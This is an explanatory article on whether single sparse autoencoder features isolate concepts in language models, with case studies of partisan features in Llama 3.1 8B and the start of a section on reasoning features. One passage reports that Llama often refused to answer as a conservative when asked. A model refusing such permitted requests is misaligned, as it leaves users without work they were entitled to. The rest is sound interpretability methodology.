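# Whether single sparse autoencoder features isolate concepts, and what training scale changes

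## What it means for one feature to isolate a concept

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to predict the next token. Interpretability researchers study how neural networks work inside. They try to find which properties of the text the activations encode, such as whether it is in French or whether a Republican wrote it. A concept is a property of this kind that people can label.

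A single neuron, one number in the list, usually does not isolate a concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed explanation for such mixtures is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and that each concept has its own direction, a weighted combination of neurons. When directions outnumber neurons, some of them must overlap, so a reading along one direction picks up interference from others.

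Superposition works well when concepts are rare. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case, which stores two concepts in one number. The number goes up by 1 when the first concept is present and down by 1 when the second is, so its sign shows which one is present. This fails only when both are present and cancel to zero. If each occurs independently in 1% of inputs, that happens on one input in ten thousand. The best purely linear readout recovers only half of each concept's variance, however rare the concepts are, so good recovery here needs a nonlinear step.

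### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a two-layer network that researchers train, without labels, on the activations of a finished language model. Its first layer, the encoder, turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $f$ in which nearly all entries are zero. Its second layer, the decoder, rebuilds $x$ from that list:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

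Each entry $f_i$ is the value of one feature; many papers call the feature a latent. Row $i$ of $W_{enc}$ is the feature's encoder direction, which determines when the feature is active. Column $i$ of $W_{dec}$ is its decoder direction, which enters the reconstruction in proportion to $f_i$. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. Training usually minimises a loss with two parts:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f)$$

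The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises lists with too much activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jumping Ahead* that, for a given training method and number of features, making the list sparser typically makes the reconstruction less accurate.

Neither part of the loss involves concepts. A low loss means that a few active features are enough to rebuild the activations, but it doesn't show whether any one of those features matches a property that people would name.

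Sparse autoencoders commonly enforce sparsity in one of three ways. The oldest uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, together with an L1 penalty on the sum of all feature values. This penalty grows with the size of each value, so it makes active features too small. For example, if one feature alone accounts for a direction and its correct value is $a$, minimising $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$ over its value $f$ gives $f = a - \lambda/2$ whenever the feature is active.

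TopK removes the penalty. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero, as in OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024). This fixes the number of active features exactly, but whether a feature is active then depends on how large the other features are on the same token.

The JumpReLU method of Rajamanoharan and colleagues gives each feature its own threshold $\theta_i$. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. The penalty counts active features, regardless of how strongly they activate. This count changes only in jumps, so it provides no gradient for adjusting the thresholds. Training therefore estimates a gradient from values close to each threshold.

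The choice of activation function affects how well a feature isolates a concept. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this with a feature whose raw score is high when its concept is present, and low but sometimes still positive when the concept is absent. ReLU keeps all the low positive scores, which are false positives. Shifting every score down removes them but also understates the real responses. A threshold removes the false positives without changing the real responses.

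When Bricken and colleagues published their results in October 2023, the hope behind the method was that each SAE feature would have one meaning, where neurons had several. They trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer model and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features closely. A team member scored 162 neurons and features for interpretability across their whole range of activation, without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the annotator could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. They claimed that features are much closer to having a single meaning than neurons are, but cautioned that some polysemanticity, the property of responding to several unrelated things, "may be hiding in low activations".

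### Dictionary size, training amount and L0

Scaling up an SAE can mean different things. Dictionary size, or width, is the number of features. Bricken and colleagues varied it from 512 to 131,072 on the same 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues reached 16 million on activations from GPT-4. Training amount is the number of distinct activations used to train the SAE and the number of passes over them. The Anthropic work used 8 billion data points, and OpenAI trained its largest dictionary on 40 billion tokens. L0 is the average number of features active on one token. TopK sets L0 directly, while the other two methods control it through $\lambda$.

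Changing one of these often changes another. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs before its loss stops improving grows roughly as the 0.6th power of dictionary size for GPT-2 small and the 0.65th power for GPT-4, so a dictionary ten times as large needs about four times the data. Many comparisons hold the data fixed instead. SAEBench, a public benchmark that Shi and colleagues describe, used 500 million tokens for each dictionary at widths from about 4,000 to 65,000. At an L0 of 80, the average feature is active about 10 million times during training in a dictionary of 4,096 features, and about 600,000 times in a dictionary of 65,536. If the wider dictionary has worse features, the cause may be its width or that each feature had fewer activations to learn from.

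L0 also affects what the features respond to. Shi and colleagues cite work in which too low an L0 produced features that mix correlated concepts, and too high an L0 produced a different, degenerate kind of mixture. In the GPT-2 experiments of Gao and colleagues, the best single feature for a known concept generally picked it out better as dictionary size grew, but got better and then worse as L0 increased. Bricken and colleagues reported a subjective impression that training on more data made features "sharper".

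### Three demands

For a feature to isolate a concept, it should meet three demands, each of which an experiment can check.

It should produce few false positives. The usual measure is precision, the share of the feature's active cases in which the concept is present.

It should also produce few false negatives. Recall, the share of the concept's cases in which the feature is active, measures this.

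The feature should also respond to the concept itself rather than to a correlated cue, meaning another property that tends to accompany the concept.

Bricken and colleagues checked the first two, which they called specificity and sensitivity, on features for kinds of text that a computer could identify. One of these features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data and 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. An Arabic token is therefore some 3,300 times as likely as a non-Arabic token to activate it. Precision rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when it is strongly active. Recall is weaker. In a random sample of text, the feature missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic feature was active on exactly those five. Several features together represent Arabic in this dictionary. This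 was a favourable case, since the team had picked features that would be easy to analyse.

Correlated cues are harder to catch because the cue and the concept appear together in ordinary text, so a feature that tracks only the cue can have good precision and recall. One example comes from work on models that predict chess moves, reviewed by Shi and colleagues. Classifiers reading a chess model with random weights, which had learned nothing about the game, still scored 0.89 out of 1 at judging whether a player could castle, because castling rights correlate with the move number and the notation of the transcript. In the same study, SAE features from an early layer of a trained model scored 0.52 at reconstructing the board, but the score fell to 0.01 when the researchers left out pieces still on their starting squares, whose positions are easy to guess. Detecting that a feature tracks a cue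 requires cases where the cue or the concept appears without the other.

A feature has a value for every token, while a concept such as the writer's political party belongs to a whole text. An experimenter therefore has to combine the token values, for instance by taking their mean or maximum. If a feature is active on only one token in a thousand, its mean will be far smaller than its maximum.

### What top-activating examples leave out

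The most common way to interpret a feature is to collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they share. Automated versions give the texts to a language model and ask it for a description. This method does not fully test any of the three demands.

Looking at a feature's strongest examples reveals false positives only at the top of its activation range. The Arabic feature would look flawless, because those examples leave out the weak activations, three quarters of which are not Arabic. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes a more basic problem in an older language model. The top sentences for one neuron were questions about the meaning of songs when they came from the website Quora, statements beginning with a date when they came from Wikipedia, and characters taking things out of bags and pockets when they came from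 novels. The team then showed annotators sets of ten sentences without saying how they had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top sets for 25 neurons, 82% of the top sets for 33 random directions, and only 14% of 29 sets of random sentences. The samples are small, and these are neurons rather than SAE features, but the result for random directions means that a clear pattern among the top examples is weak evidence that a direction has any particular meaning.

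Top examples cannot reveal false negatives, because they include only texts on which the feature was active. This tends to make descriptions too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello", the description will probably just say "Tom". In that study's informal check of a subset of features, about half the descriptions were near-perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a feature with a published label about web development that actually responds to the programming language Dart. Another, labelled as third-person singular verbs, responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

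Papers on this subject often report that such descriptions have high recall and low precision, because they score the description as a predictor of when the feature activates. Isolation concerns how well the feature detects what its label names. By that measure, the "Tom" feature has perfect precision and poor recall.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, directly measured how often features fail to activate on texts that should activate them. They sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, and kept the 2,061 that were active often enough and still responded to short extracts. A language model then wrote ten new texts for each feature, resembling those that activate it. Most features responded to most of their new texts, but of the 1,347 with high interpretability scores, 82 (6%) responded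 to half or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. The new texts do not seem to be at fault, because human judges found 79% of those that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for further real examples. The 6% figure may understate the problem, since the filter removed rare features and those that need a long context. The test is also lenient, because the new texts resemble ones that already activate the feature, and these can cover only a narrow part of the concept on its label. One known cause of these failures is feature absorption, in which a general feature does not activate on cases that a more specific feature represents instead.

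A cue correlated with the concept appears alongside it in the feature's top-activating examples, so reading more of these examples does not show which of the two activates the feature.

### Two features with the same effect size

Studies of single features often report one number for how well a feature separates texts with the concept from texts without it. Cohen's d is the difference between the two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation. For groups of equal size,

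$$d = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_0^2)/2}}$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation in each group. The AUC, short for area under the curve, is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

In a hypothetical set of 2,000 texts, half contain a concept and half don't. Feature A is active on 20% of the concept texts and 1% of the others, and its value is 1 when active and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 0.20 on the concept texts and 0.01 on the others, with variances of 0.16 and about 0.01. The pooled standard deviation is therefore about 0.29, and Cohen's d is about 0.65. A random concept text has a higher value than a random other text 19.8% of the time and ties with it 79.4% of the time. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.595.

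Feature B is active on nearly every text. Its values follow a normal distribution in each group, with the same spread, and the concept texts sit higher by the same d of 0.65. Its AUC is about 0.68. To use B as a detector, someone has to choose a cut-off above which it counts as firing:

| Rule for "firing" | Concept texts caught (recall) | Other texts caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A: any activity | 20% | 1% | 95% |
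| Feature B: any activity | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 50% |
| Feature B: above the midpoint of the two means | 63% | 37% | 63% |
| Feature B: cut-off strict enough to match A's recall | 20% | 7% | 75% |

Feature A is reliable when it is active but misses four in five concept texts. It may well detect a narrower concept within the labelled one, as can happen with feature splitting, when a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. Feature B has no good cut-off, and its activity alone reveals almost nothing about the text. It resembles the features that *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) calls dense, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. Both features have the same d, and B has the higher AUC, so identifying the kind of failure requires precision and recall, or a look at the two distributions.

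Precision also has a weakness, because it depends on how common the concept is. If only 1% of texts had the concept, feature A's precision would fall from 95% to about 17%, even though the feature, its recall and its AUC would stay the same. Precision on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to how a feature would perform on ordinary text, where most concepts are rare.

### Probes and steering

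A probe is a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, that researchers train on labeled examples to predict a concept from a model's activations or from SAE features. It gives each input a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. When the inputs are all the features of an SAE, a successful probe shows that the concept can be recovered from the features together, but not that any single feature isolates it. For example, if ten features each activate on a different tenth of the concept's cases, a probe on all ten can be perfect even though each feature has a recall of 10%.

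Training a probe on one feature at a time comes closer to testing isolation. For each of 61 labelled datasets, Gao and colleagues trained a probe on every feature and recorded the best result. However, they used each feature's value from before the TopK step, which is available even on tokens where TopK sets the feature to zero. A feature can therefore do well on this test even if it is rarely active when its concept is present.

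Steering gives evidence about what a feature causes. Researchers add a direction, often a feature's decoder direction, to the model's activations while it generates text, and see how the output changes. Bricken and colleagues did a version of this when they held their Arabic feature at its highest observed value after the prompt "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10". They report that text generated this way fits their interpretations of the features. Such a result does not show when the feature is active, because a feature can make a model more likely to write Arabic without activating on the Arabic word for "the".

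## Political party in Llama 3.1 8B

Political party is a hard concept for a single feature to isolate because an author's party shows in a text only through other properties, such as its topic, its vocabulary and the people the author attacks. The labels are certain, since the party of every member of the US Congress is public. In two papers published in June 2026, Wendy Tam, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, looked for this concept inside Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's open model with eight billion parameters.

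The first, *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), studies the Instruct version of the model, which Meta trained further to follow instructions. The data are 190,491 tweets that sitting members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023. When Tam asked the model to name the author's party from a single tweet, it was right 64.4% of the time. Some errors are unavoidable because many tweets, such as the "Happy Festivus" that Senator Rand Paul posts every December, contain nothing partisan.

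The model's activations contain more information about party than its answers do. Each of the model's 32 layers represents a token as 4,096 numbers. Tam trained a separate probe on each layer's activations at the last token of each tweet. The AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the first five layers, passed 0.92 at layer 14, and reached 0.945 by the end of the network. The rest of the work uses layer 18, where the signal is already stable and enough layers follow for a change in the activations to affect the output.

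At layer 18, the probe's scores for Republican and Democratic tweets differ by a Cohen's d of 1.94. The AUC is 0.945, or 0.935 under cross-validation, which scores each tweet with a probe trained on other tweets. These figures are for a probe, not a single feature. The probe puts a weight on all 4,096 numbers and is fitted using the party labels, whereas an SAE is trained without labels. As a rough comparison for single features, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports that the 100 features that best separate reasoning text from other text have a mean d between 0.675 and 1.043, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

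Even the probe may rely partly on something other than party. A few hundred people wrote all the tweets. If tweets by the same person appear in both the training and test folds, the probe can score higher by using that person's habits. Cross-validation would reveal this only if all of each author's tweets were kept in the same fold.

Tam also tried a simpler direction, the difference between the average Republican and the average Democratic activation. Its AUC is only 0.715, equivalent to a d of about 0.8 if both groups are normally distributed. Tam concludes that the partisan representation has several dimensions. The gap does not require that, because the probe is also a single direction and reaches 0.945. If the two groups have means $\mu_R$ and $\mu_D$ and share a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the 4,096 numbers vary together within a party, then the best single direction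 for telling them apart is

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_R - \mu_D)$$

The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$, which the plain difference of means lacks, gives less weight to directions that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to party, such as a tweet's length or subject. One direction can therefore be enough to read party from the activations, if labels are available to find it.

### From a dense code to five partisan features

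Tam then trained SAEs with 32,768 features, eight times the number of activations, to see what the partisan direction consists of. The first runs, which used an L1 penalty, reconstructed the activations well, but more than 27,000 features, or 82%, were active on an average input. This is not usefully sparse. There are over six times as many active features as numbers to reconstruct, so the SAE can reconstruct them well without its features being selective. The likely cause to check first is usually a penalty too weak for the scale of the activations.

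Switching to TopK with k = 64 fixed this because it allows at most 64 features to be active on a tweet. The number of features stayed the same, so the failure depended on how training enforced sparsity, and fixing it did not require a larger dictionary.

A new probe, trained on the values of all 32,768 TopK features, reached an AUC of 0.911 at layer 18, compared with 0.935 for the probe on the original activations. The SAE therefore kept most of the information about party. Because the probe used every feature, this result does not show that a single feature contains that information.

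To find features with partisan content, Tam took the ten with the largest weights in this probe and read the 30 tweets that activated each most strongly. Five of the features were recognisably partisan. The table lists these five and two others. Some of its descriptions come from Tam's second paper, *The Neutral Mask* (2026), which uses features with the same numbers and the same counts.

| Feature | Content of the top tweets | Split by party |
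|---|---|---|
| 9036 | Attacks on the Biden administration | 30 Republican, 0 Democratic |
| 19268 | Voting rights, progressive legislation | 0 Republican, 30 Democratic |
| 27699 | Republican opposition framing | 30 Republican, 0 Democratic |
| 27872 | Crime and inflation | 29 Republican, 1 Democratic |
| 12677 | Social justice, abortion and guns | 2 Republican, 28 Democratic |
| 7612 | Angry conflict, from both parties | 16 to 14 |
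| 32143 | Numbered lists, citations, formal questions | 18 Republican, 2 Democratic |

Each of the five partisan features covers a set of talking points rather than a party as a whole. Feature 9036, for example, responds to attacks on Joe Biden's administration, so it cannot identify Republicans in tweets from before he took office in January 2021, about two thirds of the way through the period. It would also misclassify a Democrat who attacked Biden, though such tweets may be too rare to appear among the top 30. The five features may isolate narrower concepts well, but they are at best partial features for party.

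Feature 7612 has one of the ten largest weights, yet its top tweets come almost equally from both parties. Tam attributes its rank to the variance of its activations. Its weaker activations could also come more often from one party, even though the strongest do not. Or the weight might correct for other features. If several Republican features also respond to angry language in general, a weight on 7612 can subtract the part of that response that both parties share. A regression weight measures what a feature adds when all the others are included, so a large weight is not evidence that the feature separates the parties by itself.

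### High counts with low recall

Tam describes the five features as active almost exclusively on tweets from one party. The evidence is 30 tweets per feature. A split of 30 to 0 is far too lopsided to be chance, even after a search through 32,768 features, although the tweets may not be independent if a few members posted similar messages many times. The counts don't show how each feature behaves on the rest of the tweets.

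TopK allows an estimate of how many there are. With 64 active features on each of 190,491 tweets, there are about 12.2 million activations to divide among 32,768 features:

$$\frac{190{,}491 \times 64}{32{,}768} \approx 372$$

The average feature is active on about 372 tweets, or 0.2% of the dataset. The 30 tweets that activate it most strongly make up 8% of these, and they are the most likely to appear to fit a single concept. Precision on the other 92% could be much lower, as it was for the weak activations of the Arabic feature in Anthropic's small model.

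Suppose, generously, that a feature activates on 372 tweets, the average number, and that all of them are Republican. Its precision is then perfect, but if half of all the tweets are Republican, its recall is 372 out of about 95,000, or 0.4%. A feature with no false positives and recall $r$ has an AUC of $0.5 + r/2$, or 0.502 here. Cohen's d is about 0.09 if the feature has the same value whenever it is active, and lower if its value varies. Such a feature would show a split of 30 to 0 and still be almost useless for telling which party wrote a random tweet.

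The five features have large weights and may well be much more active than average. But even with no false positives, a feature would have to be active on a fifth of all Republican tweets to reach an AUC of 0.6. That is about 19,000 tweets, some 50 times the average. Tam does not report how many tweets each feature is active on, its d, or its AUC, so where each feature falls between these cases is unknown. All three measures can be computed quickly from the stored feature values.

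Other studies of ideology come close to these measurements without quite supplying them. He, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SAE-SSV*, ranked the features of public SAEs by how well they separate left-leaning from right-leaning statements. Their statements come in matched pairs on the same issue, which removes some of the topic cues that congressional tweets contain. The ranking uses the F-statistic, the variance between the two groups divided by the variance within them. For two groups of $n$ texts each, it is directly related to Cohen's d:

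$$F = \frac{n\,d^2}{2}$$

Ranking by F is therefore the same as ranking by the size of d. However, the values He and colleagues list for individual features are the weights in a finished steering vector, and d cannot be recovered from them.

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, do measure AUC, but for written descriptions of the features. They converted 114,000 speeches from the Congress of 2005–07 into embeddings, single vectors that each summarise a whole text, and trained an SAE with about 1,000 features on them. They selected 20 features that together predict the speaker's party, and a language model described each one. Another model then judged which descriptions applied to each of 12,000 new speeches. Together the 20 descriptions predicted party with an AUC of 0.70, and 15 of them contributed statistically significantly. For example,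 "discusses illegal immigration" points to Republicans, and "criticizes tax breaks for the wealthy" points to Democrats.

These descriptions cover topics and positions, much like Tam's five features. Movva and colleagues also tested descriptions on predicting which of two headlines attracts more clicks. Individually, the 15 significant descriptions had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.58, while all 20 together reached 0.69. Predicting clicks is a different task from predicting party, and a description can lose information that the feature had. Still, this pattern is what one would expect if each feature picks up a narrow property and prediction depends on combining them.

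### The same features outside the tweets

Features that look partisan among congressional tweets may respond to something else in other text. *The Neutral Mask* provides some evidence by applying the dictionary trained on tweets to 84 short prompts. Some are political ("Abortion access in America should be..."), some are historical or scientific, and others are unrelated to politics ("The best way to cook a steak is..."). Tam ran the prompts through both the Instruct model and the base model, which has had no instruction training.

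In the base model, feature 12677 was active on six prompts. Three were about abortion, the American Civil Liberties Union and Planned Parenthood, which fits its top tweets on social justice. The other three, about healthy breakfasts, retirement savings and buying a car, were unrelated to its description, even though 28 of its top 30 tweets came from Democrats. Tam notes that the feature seemed to respond more weakly to these consumer prompts. Six prompts are too few to estimate its precision, and the dictionary was trained on the Instruct model's activations. But the case resembles the BERT neurons whose top sentences had a different theme in each collection of text. A feature's top examples can only show that it responds to topics the collection contains.

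Feature 32143 shows a correlated cue more directly. Its top tweets cover subjects as different as the Afghanistan withdrawal, fentanyl, civil rights and Chinese military spending, but they share a format of numbered items, lettered sub-points and citations, and the tone of a formal investigation. Eighteen of the 20 tweets that Tam counted (90%) came from Republicans. This is close to the 93% for feature 12677, so the difference between the two features was clear only from reading the tweets, not from the party counts. Feature 32143's top tweets probably came mostly from Republicans because Republicans used this format more often in this collection.

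Steering does not separate content from style very well either. Tam added single decoder directions to the activations at layer 18 and measured the change in the partisan score, which is the position along the original probe's direction. At the highest strength, the two features classed as policy, 9036 and 19268, moved the score by 1.46 and 1.28, while two features classed as style moved it by 1.29 and 1.16. The size of each shift depends on the angle between the feature and the probe direction, regardless of what the model then writes. Style features can evidently lie about as close to the partisan direction as features for political content.

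The generated text is better evidence, though the published examples vary in strength. Without steering, the base model continued a prompt about federal diversity programmes by calling them "not only a good idea, they are the law". With feature 9036 added, it called them "a joke", a clear reversal in the direction the feature's top tweets suggest. In one example for feature 19268, the steered base model completed a prompt on abortion access with "a right, not a privilege" and an argument about low-income people. The unsteered base model began with exactly the same words, so most of the apparent effect was present without steering.

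### Whether the Instruct model lacks policy features

*The Neutral Mask* reports that the five policy features are "completely inactive" in the Instruct model, with values of zero on all 84 prompts. The Instruct model also used 244 different features across the prompts, compared with 706 for the base model. Tam argues that instruction training leaves the partisan direction in place but disconnects it from what the model writes.

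The claim cannot be literally true, because these features were found in the Instruct model's activations on tweets. The features are inactive on these 84 prompts, which is a much narrower finding, and there are several reasons to expect it even if instruction training did not change them.

Nearly all features are inactive on nearly all inputs. At the average rate of 0.2%, five features would produce 0.8 activations over 84 prompts, and the chance of seeing none would be about 44%. This estimate is rough because many of the prompts are political, and politically important features should be more active than average. But the base model, used for comparison, was not very different. The paper identifies seven activations there, one of feature 9036 and six of feature 12677, and three were on the consumer prompts.

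TopK also makes it less informative that, as Tam stresses, the features were zero rather than just weaker. It sets a feature with a positive raw score to exactly zero whenever 64 others score higher. On an input unlike any tweet, features that respond to the unfamiliar format could take up those 64 places. The raw scores from before the TopK step would show whether the policy features had stopped responding or had narrowly missed selection.

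The prompts seem to differ from the tweets. On the tweets, the average partisan score is −0.086 for Democrats and 0.080 for Republicans. The Instruct model's 84 prompts average 0.169, further to the Republican side than the average Republican tweet, even though the list includes advice on steak and the model's answers are balanced. Tam rightly declines to read this as a conservative leaning. The score's lack of political meaning on these prompts also suggests that tools fitted to tweets may not work on them.

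The prompt format may have added to the mismatch. In the first paper, the Instruct model continued the prompt's sentence, completing "Medicare for All would" with "be a step back for patient care". In the second, it began a new sentence, "Medicare for All is a proposed healthcare reform". The model does this when special markers present the prompt as a user's message in a chat. If the second experiment used such markers and read the activations at the last of them, all 84 inputs ended on the same token. This would help explain why the Instruct model used so few features and why its scores fell in such a narrow range.

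Tam splits the average score of 0.169 into three parts. The decoder bias, the constant in an SAE's reconstruction, contributes 0.114 (68%), the active features 0.041 (24%) and the reconstruction error 0.013 (8%). About 34 of the active features move the score towards the Republican side by a total of 0.232, and about 30 move it the other way by 0.191, which leaves the net 0.041. Feature 32143, which tracks format, accounts for 79% of that net contribution, or about a fifth of the total score.

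Most of the score is therefore the same for every prompt and cannot reflect what a prompt is about. Tam explains the constant as the average position of congressional tweets on the partisan axis. Unless the two calculations used different zero points, the published numbers do not fit that explanation, because any average over the tweets must lie between the two party means, −0.086 and 0.080, and the constant is 0.114. A decoder bias does not have to equal the average of the data, because features that are active on most inputs can represent part of that average. The split of the score between bias and features thus depends partly on how training happened to divide the average between them. The 8% share for error does not show that the autoencoder fits well overall, since it measures error along one direction out of 4,096.

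Tam's explanation and the mismatch between tweets and prompts both predict zeros, so finding zeros is not evidence for one over the other. Running the Instruct model on new partisan tweets, then on the same content rewritten as questions to a chatbot, would separate the effect of content from the effect of format. Training an SAE on ordinary conversations as well as tweets would be a further check.

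### Six tweets per feature

A dictionary of 32,768 features is large for 190,491 tweets. If each tweet supplied one vector, as the description of one code per tweet implies, the SAE had about 5.8 distinct training examples per feature. Tam made 50 passes over the data, so the SAE processed 9.5 million vectors, but 49 of every 50 were repeats.

Other SAEs have had far more data for their size:

| SAE | Distinct inputs | Features | Inputs per feature |
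|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's one-layer model | 8 billion | 4,096 | about 2 million |
| SAEBench, widest dictionary | 500 million | 65,536 | about 7,600 |
| OpenAI's largest, on GPT-4 | 40 billion | 16 million | about 2,500 |
| Movva and colleagues, speeches | 114,000 | about 1,000 | about 114 |
| Tam, tweets | 190,491 | 32,768 | 5.8 |

Some of these inputs are single tokens and others are whole texts, so they are not equivalent. Tam also stored activations for every token, which took up about 130 times as much space as the last-token vectors. Training the SAEs on all of them would have given roughly 770 inputs per feature, still fewer than for the other SAEs trained on tokens. Tokens from the same tweet also have much in common.

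Each tweet activates many features, so a feature learns from an average of 372 tweets, as calculated earlier, rather than six. That is still few for choosing a direction in 4,096 dimensions. With fewer examples than dimensions, many directions fit the tweets about equally well, and training may settle on one that includes incidental details of those tweets, such as a hashtag, a member's signature phrase, or a message that several offices posted on the same day. More passes fit the direction more closely to the same 372 tweets, but they add no new tweets that could help separate the concept from those details.

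Training on too few distinct examples is therefore a plausible reason for features like 7612 and for the half of the top ten that Tam could not clearly interpret. Undertraining in the sense of too few passes is a less plausible reason, because there were 50.

None of this proves that the amount of training caused the poor isolation. The papers describe no experiment that trains several SAEs on different numbers of tweets, with dictionary size and k held fixed, to check whether the features improve. Using ten times as many tweets would raise the ratio from 5.8 to 58, but so would using a tenth as many features, which would probably merge narrow features into broader ones. A single dictionary cannot show whether either change would help.

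One comparison in Tam's results suggests that undertraining is not the whole explanation. The SAEs for different layers were trained on the same tweets, with the same width and k. At layer 18, the probe on the SAE's code scored 2.4 points of AUC below the probe on the activations, but at the final layer the two were almost level, at about 0.94. The same amount of data was evidently enough to preserve information about party at the final layer but not quite enough at layer 18. Tam suggests that the model spreads partisanship over many directions in its middle layers and gathers it into fewer later. If so, the way the model represents the concept is part of the cause. However, the comparison concerns the whole code, so the final layer might also have no single feature for party.

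The absence of such a feature at layer 18 is weak evidence in any case, because a second training run on the same tweets might produce a broader partisan feature or lose one of the five. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that many features in one SAE had no counterpart in another, and that these unmatched features were often quite interpretable.

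### Political features in public dictionaries

Research groups train public SAEs on large collections of general text, which avoids the shortage of tweets. He and colleagues used a public SAE with about 32,000 features for Llama 3.1 8B, so the model family and number of features are nearly the same as Tam's. If a narrow training set were the only reason for mixed results, the features that matter most for political leaning should look political in this SAE.

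Many of the features in the steering vector seem related to politics. The ten with the largest weights include features that the public site Neuronpedia describes as colonisation, debates within the Democratic Party, and political ideologies in legislation. However, the feature with the second-largest weight is described as criticism related to exercise and fitness, and another of the ten responds to punctuation. The list for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model of similar size, includes medical research and emotional expressions about relationships. Some of these descriptions may be wrong. A steering weight also reflects how a feature affects the output alongside the others, rather than when the feature is active. With those reservations, features that seem unrelated to politics appear even when an SAE is trained on general text, so training on too few tweets cannot explain all of them.

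*When Models Refuse* (2025), by Shariar Kabir of the Bangladesh University of Engineering and Technology, counts political features instead of examining them one at a time. It compares the Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B and proposes a property called ideological depth, which combines how readily a model adopts a political viewpoint on request with how many political features it has. When asked to answer as a conservative, Llama often refused, while Gemma usually complied. Kabir argues that Llama refuses because it lacks the necessary internal features, not because of a safety rule.

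The counts come from public SAEs with 131,000 features each. Over 126 political statements, 18,458 features were active in Gemma and 4,412 in Llama, and an average statement activated 7.3 times as many features in Gemma as in Llama. These counts include every feature active on any token of a political statement apart from the opening marker, so a feature for commas or for the word "should" would count, though the abstract calls them "distinct political features". A stricter selection, based on whether features were more active or more frequent on one side of contrasting examples, left 71 in Gemma and 16 in Llama.

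Neither ratio necessarily reflects a difference between the models. Kabir matched the SAEs on dictionary size and argues that their training texts were comparable, but the number of features active on a statement depends on L0, which can differ greatly between SAEs of the same size. Kabir also applied the Llama SAE to the Instruct model, although it was trained on the base model. Feature splitting can inflate any count. If a dictionary divides one political concept into ten narrow features, the concept counts ten times, so a higher count may mean either richer political knowledge or a finer division of the same knowledge.

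To support the count, Kabir set Gemma's 71 selected features to zero. This sharply increased the model's refusals on most topics, which suggests that some of the features matter for answering. Because Kabir removed them all together, the result does not show that any one of them isolates a political concept. Kabir also acknowledges that removing them may have damaged other abilities. Removing 71 equally active features with no political content would show how much of the increase is specific to politics.

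Tam's probes provide a separate reason to doubt that Llama's low count means missing knowledge. Kabir took Llama's features from layer 14, where the AUC of Tam's probe for political party passes 0.92 in the same Instruct model. Recognising a partisan tweet is easier than arguing a conservative position, so Llama may still lack something that Gemma has. But layer 14 clearly contains information about political alignment, which the count of 16 selected features does not reflect.

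## Reasoning text in Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill

Tam reports no effect sizes for the partisan features in Llama 3.1 8B. Effect sizes are available for features linked to reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, George Ma of UC Berkeley and three colleagues tested in detail what those effect sizes prove.

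Reasoning text here means text that works through a problem step by step, such as the chain of thought that many language models write before they answer. It has characteristic words and phrases, including "wait", "therefore" and "first, I need to". A feature that detects only these words and phrases could separate reasoning text from ordinary text about as well as a feature that detects reasoning.

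Ma and colleagues call a feature a genuine reasoning feature if it is far more active on reasoning than on other text, does not activate on other text that contains phrases typical of reasoning, and stays active when a paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the logic.

### Ranking features by effect size

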